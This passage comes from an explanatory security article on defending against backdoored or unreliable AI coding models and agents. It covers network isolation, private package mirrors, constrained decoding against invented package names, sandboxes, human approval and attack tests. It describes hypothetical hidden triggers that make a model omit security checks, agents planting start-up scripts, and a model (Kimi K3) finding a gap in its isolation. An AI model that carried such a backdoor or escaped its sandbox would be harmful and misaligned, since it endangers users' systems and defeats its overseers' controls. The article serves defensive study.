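In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford argues that there is no evidence of backdoors or spying in DeepSeek's weights, and that CAISI spread fear in its report to protect American companies. The best argument for his position is that people who accuse a company of sabotage should have to provide evidence. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and look for a backdoor, which outsiders can't do with a closed model such as Claude. The US government would also have had strong reason to publicise a backdoor if it had found one.

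Hartford is right that CAISI's report contains no such evidence, but the published findings don't describe a search for it either. The network test he suggests, like the one described earlier, wouldn't reveal a trigger for insecure code. He also complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the American models it used was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Hartford makes open models, including the uncensored Dolphin series, so he too has an interest in how people see them.

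Kaplan would treat a model with tools as an insider risk, even without proof against its developer. He compares it to a new accountant, whose access to the bank account a firm limits without suspecting her of theft. Nobody can read the intentions of either, and both can do damage with the access they receive. He applies this to Western companies as well as Chinese ones, which is consistent because the precedent he relies on is American. The argument is strong for agents that can send email or change files, but it includes no estimate of how likely sabotage is, so it doesn't help a firm decide how much to spend on preventing it.

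Booz Allen goes further and recommends that the US government block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure. Its main argument is that removing them later would be expensive. The United States is still spending billions of dollars to remove equipment made by China's Huawei and ZTE from its telephone networks. Help Net Security reports that Qwen3-Coder already comes with several widely used programming tools. If, for example, removing a model later costs 20 times as much as choosing a different one now, avoiding it is worthwhile when the chance of having to remove it exceeds 5%, counting only replacement costs. A government could reasonably act on that risk without proof of sabotage, especially for a power station or a weapons system.

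The calculation leaves out the benefits the government gives up in the meantime. Sai Molige of the security company Forescout told ITPro that Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less to run. They can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face used one to help contain the attack by OpenAI's agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, noted afterwards that the safeguards on leading closed models can block defenders as well as attackers. A ban based on country would also miss an altered copy of an American model.

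Assaf Morag of the security company Flare told ITPro that the largest risks often lie in data handling, suppliers, legal compliance and day-to-day security, not necessarily in the model's weights. Molige advises companies to scan generated code intended for production or government-related systems, whichever model produced it.

The measured rates support them. If a model writes working but insecure code 20% of the time, a company that generates 10,000 programs will get about 2,000 insecure ones by accident. A hidden trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000 would add at most about one more. That one could still do the most damage if the attacker had aimed it at a valuable system and knew where to look, but other attackers can also search for the 2,000.

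## Which of these harms does cutting the network prevent?

Cutting the network stops data from leaving the machine and stops outside programs and instructions from reaching it. It only delays the harm from malicious packages, and it does not prevent slanted advice, deleted files or most insecure code.

The table shows the effect of cutting the network in each of the four deployments described at the start. The first three already have no outbound connection, so their columns show the effect of their existing isolation. The last column shows what would change if the owner of a connected agent cut its connections.

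| Harm | Isolated chat | Isolated coding assistant | Local agent | Connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Delays |
| Malicious packages | Delays | Delays | Delays | Delays |
| Slanted advice | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Agent damages files or settings | No tools | No tools | Does nothing | Does nothing |
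| Agent leaves a script that sends data later | No tools | No tools | Delays | Delays |
| Agent sends data out or fetches a program | No tools | No tools | Stops | Stops |

Insecure code causes harm on the machine that runs the finished program, so keeping the model's own machine offline doesn't prevent it. A connected agent may be able to publish its code directly. Without a connection, a person has to move the code to the server, which leaves time to test it.

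An isolated machine can't download a package, so the installation fails. But the package's name may stay in the project's list of required packages, where a connected build machine will find it. Someone who reads the installation command in an isolated chat may also type it on another computer.

Cutting the network doesn't stop a model from showing slanted advice on the screen or an agent from deleting files on the machine where it runs. If an agent plants a script, such as the altered start-up file in *Kerkoporta*, cutting the network delays the harm only until the machine goes online again.

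Isolation helps most against the harms marked "Stops", provided the owner has also closed the indirect paths described earlier, such as email and shared repositories.

### How far to restrict the network

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to DIGIT, it recommends denying network access by default and permitting only the connections an agent needs. The advice ranks network restrictions on four levels, from the lowest, unrestricted access, to the highest, no external access and a locally hosted model.

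The same advice has a separate scale for the computer itself, with an agent running alongside other work without isolation at the bottom and one on dedicated hardware at the top. A developer who runs an offline agent on a laptop full of other clients' projects would be at the top of the network scale but at the bottom of this one. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants a sandbox to control what an agent can reach both locally and over a network.

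If an agent does need the internet, its owner can use an allowlist, which permits named destinations and blocks the rest. An allowlist doesn't protect against harmful content on the sites it permits. ProjectDiscovery's script, for example, was on GitHub, which many developers need. For such cases, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet and can hold unusual requests for a person to approve.

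Isolation also stops automatic updates to the inference software, so somebody has to manually install fixes for flaws like those in llama.cpp and Ollama. The model can't look up current documentation either, so the owner has to supply it or accept outdated answers.

### Security tests on generated code

The NCSC has warned that AI-generated code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. Defra, the British environment department, permits such code but tells its developers to treat it like any third-party contribution. AI-generated code must pass the same security checks as hand-written code, including a scan for passwords and keys that a model may have written into it.

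Testing every program before release has a large advantage over testing the model, because the firm doesn't have to find the trigger. If the trigger was in the developer's prompt and the model responded to it, the flaw is in the program being tested.

The tests still have to recognise the flaw. Surikov, whose scans of first drafts from Claude models came up earlier, also measured how much an automatic cycle of testing and repair can achieve:

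1. The model writes a program.
2. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, examine it, and so does a second instance of the model.
3. The system adds examples of known attacks and advice on secure Python to the second instance's findings.
4. The first instance rewrites the program.
5. The scanners examine the new version.

The first drafts averaged 1.34 scanner warnings each. Repair reduced this by 42%, to 0.78. When the model also received the scanners' warnings, the reduction was 57%, to about 0.58. The share of programs without warnings rose from 31–54%, depending on the model, to 65–75%.

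Repair also caused new problems. Depending on the model and method, 15% to 22% of the rewritten programs had at least one type of warning that the first draft didn't have. A firm that repairs code automatically therefore has to scan it again afterwards.

The 57% probably overstates the gain in security, because the model had seen warnings from the same scanners that checked its repairs. Surikov didn't attack the programs or check that they still worked. He also points out that scanners miss logic errors, authentication flaws and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events). All four models were hosted, so a small self-hosted model might repair its code less well.

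Scanning also raises false alarms. Surikov cites work by Agrawal and Ahi in which a language model eliminated 91% of a scanner's false alarms by reading the surrounding code. An attack test seldom raises false alarms, but somebody has to write it and keep a working copy of the application to run it on.

### Private mirrors and fixed versions

A private mirror is a server inside the firm that holds copies of approved packages. If the build machine can install packages only from the mirror, an attempt to install any other name fails, whether the model invented the name or somebody trained the model to recommend it.

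A mirror also helps against malicious packages that download more code during installation, as the PhantomRaven packages did. If the build machine can reach only the mirror, that download fails.

Recording the exact version of each package protects a project against later changes. The project also records a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, and the package manager won't install a file whose checksum doesn't match. If a package's author adds malicious code in an update, it can't get into the project until somebody at the firm chooses the new version.

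Neither measure helps if the firm approves a malicious package by mistake. Locking packages to fixed versions also leaves old vulnerabilities in place, so somebody has to review security notices and move to newer versions.

The main drawback of a mirror is that developers have to wait for genuine packages that nobody has approved yet. Invented package names add little to this delay, because hardly any of them exist in a public registry and installing them would have failed even without a mirror.

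### Preventing invented names while the model writes

The inference software can also stop a model from writing a name that isn't on a list. PackMonitor, the method by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, watches the output for an installation command. When the model starts a package name, the software permits only tokens that could still lead to a listed name. If ℓᵥ is the model's score for token v and A is the set of permitted tokens, the probability of choosing v becomes

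P(v) = exp(ℓᵥ) / Σ exp(ℓ_w), with the sum over every token w in A, if v is in A;

P(v) = 0, otherwise.

With a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI, none of the five small open-weight models wrote an invented name in a monitored command. Their scores on an ordinary programming test didn't change, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. The largest increase was 0.58 seconds, for CodeLlama, although the paper's summary gives a maximum of 0.3 seconds.

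Other methods left more errors or did more damage to the model's programming ability. On a different set of questions, DeepSeek-Coder invented 16.1% of the packages it named. Adding relevant package names to the prompt reduced this to 12.2%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 2.7%, but also cut the share of programming exercises the model solved from 72.6% to 45.7%.

PackMonitor's guarantee is narrow. Liu and colleagues tested it only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, not on files that list a project's requirements or coding agents. Their list of allowed packages was all of PyPI, including any malicious packages registered there. A firm could use the contents of its private mirror instead, but the model might still complete a command with an approved package that is wrong for the task.

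Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared seven defences that need no further training. They asked eight open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four languages. The most effective defence on average was to look up relevant packages in a registry and add them to the prompt. It reduced the share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%, but the result depended heavily on the language:

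| Language | Invented packages, no defence | With registry lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

These are averages over the eight models. Lookup made JavaScript answers worse for seven of them, and the researchers suspect the search index or its settings caused this. Asking the models to check and revise their own answers reduced the overall average only to 25.6%. Always choosing the most probable token did equally well without extra passes. The rates are much higher than Churilov's because the models were smaller and the task was to list packages.

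All the defences did worse when the prompt contained an invented name, which can easily happen, for example when a developer pastes in a command from a faulty tutorial. Without a defence, Mistral 7B invented 47% to 77% of its packages on these prompts, although it was one of the most reliable models in the ordinary test. Registry lookup or self-checking gave the best result in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the lowest rate of invented packages was still 11.4%. A mirror checks the name at installation, so the prompt doesn't affect it.

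Existence checks can also reject correct code. Python's standard library comes with the language, so modules such as `math` aren't on PyPI. When Djire and colleagues didn't account for this, the apparent rate of invented Python packages rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. Nearly a quarter of the flagged names (7.6 of 32.3 points) were false alarms. Checking names against a list of standard modules would remove them.

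### Minimal permissions and disposable sandboxes

Agents need limits on the local machine as well as on the network. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, available on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

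For the developer's order-lookup page, minimal permissions could mean an account that can open one project folder and no saved passwords. A disposable sandbox goes further by having the agent work on a copy of the project inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the job ends, the developer takes out the proposed changes and deletes the virtual machine, along with any damage the agent did there, such as erasing the project or planting a script in a start-up file.

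NVIDIA recommends virtualisation because it separates the sandbox's operating system kernel from the host's. NVIDIA also advises owners to keep secrets away from the agent. For instance, a trusted program outside the sandbox can add a password to an approved request, so that the password never appears in the model's context. Clearing the sandbox regularly prevents old code and secrets from accumulating there.

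A sandbox doesn't fix insecure code, such as an unsafe database query, that the developer takes out of it. The NCSC warns that agents could also find weaknesses in such controls and escape, and Kimi K3 found a gap in its isolation in the test described earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends separating the agent from the inference service where possible.

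The drawbacks are mostly preparation and inconvenience. Somebody has to build a clean virtual machine image with the right tools, and an agent without passwords can't finish jobs that need them. The joint guidance advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

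### Approval by a person

A harness can hold a tool call until a person approves it, which gives the owner a chance to catch both accidents and planted behaviour. In *Kerkoporta*'s example of the search for to-do notes, someone approving each call would have seen the harmful one before it ran.

Approval works poorly when there are too many calls to review. At ten seconds each, reviewing 300 calls a day would take 50 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that agents can act faster than humans can review their actions. Many developers give up on approval and let the harness accept every call automatically, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

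Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions, according to Help Net Security. Coding agents mostly run commands, so this rule is more practical with a sandbox, where the agent can run routine commands freely and ask for approval only before something leaves the sandbox. If the agent then made ten requests a day, the owner could spend two minutes on each, or 20 minutes in total.

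NVIDIA adds that a person should approve every action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. Approving one network connection and letting all later ones through is "not an adequate control". The approver also has to understand the request. An unexpected email to an outside address is easy to recognise, but a one-line change to a security setting may look routine.

### Independent sources for important advice

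None of these technical limits makes the model's advice more reliable. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its sandbox guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

For an important decision, a firm can separate collecting facts from ranking the options. In the pump example, before consulting the model, the buyer could write a form with fields for each supplier's price, delivery time, warranty and recent recalls. The model fills in the form from the bids and gives a page number for every entry. The buyer then checks the entries and ranks the suppliers with a formula chosen beforehand.

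A model trained to favour Northgate could no longer do so by reordering the list. It would have to misstate a fact, which the buyer could check using the page number, or leave a visible blank. Suppliers seldom mention recalls in their bids, so the buyer should get that information from a regulator or a trade body.

This can take an hour or more per purchase, so it makes sense for a large contract but not for a small purchase such as a box of screws. It also misses problems that nobody thought to put on the form. Unlike the package defences, it has no measured success rate.

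### A firm with an isolated assistant and a public website

Suppose the developer's firm now lets customers look up their own orders on a public website. The coding assistant runs on a machine with no outbound connection. The developer copies the code it writes to a build server, which installs the packages and puts the site online.

The code contains three problems. The first is the accidental SQL injection flaw from the earlier example. The second is an invented package name that a stranger has since registered. The third is deliberate. Somebody has altered the model so that, when a prompt contains the firm's name, it leaves out the check that an order belongs to the customer requesting it.

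| Check | Accidental SQL injection | Invented package | Deliberately missing ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the assistant | No effect | Delays the installation | No effect |
| Private mirror | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
| Code scanner | Often finds it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| Attack tests | Find it if they try the name field | May run after the installation | Find it if one customer requests another's order |
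| Review by a colleague | May find it | May notice the unfamiliar name | May notice that a step is missing |
| Limits on the live server | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Little effect |

A scanner can search for the recognisable pattern of the SQL injection flaw, and an attack test can check for the flaw by entering database code in the name field. If both miss it, a database account that can only read orders would stop an attacker from changing or deleting them, but not from reading them.

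The build fails because the mirror doesn't contain the invented package. The developer then has to choose a real package or ask for approval of this one. Whoever handles the request can check the registry's records, and a recent first upload from an unknown account would be a reason to refuse.

The missing ownership check is hardest to find because every line of the program is legitimate. The page is supposed to read orders, so a scanner won't flag the code and a limited database account won't block the query. A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's order would reveal the flaw immediately, but somebody has to think of it. Models also make this mistake without sabotage, so the firm has good reason to write the test even if it trusts the model.

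Comparing the weights with the developer's original could reveal tampering by a third party, but not behaviour planted by the developer. More training might not remove the behaviour. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments.

Checking a scanner's warnings is manageable for a small firm. Suppose the firm generates 1,000 programs a year and 200 are insecure. In the SecurityEval benchmark, CodeQL found about a quarter as many flaws as people did. At that rate, a scanner would catch about 50 of the 200. If it also wrongly flagged a tenth of the 800 secure programs, the developers would have 130 warnings to investigate, 80 of them false. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 33 hours a year.

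The firm relies on attack tests and review to catch the remaining 150 insecure programs. It can write tests for models' most common mistakes, such as log injection and cross-site scripting, and reuse them on every program. The ownership test takes more work because each application has different rules about who may see what. If a page fails this test, the developer restores the missing check, whatever the cause, and then runs the same test on every other page the model has written.
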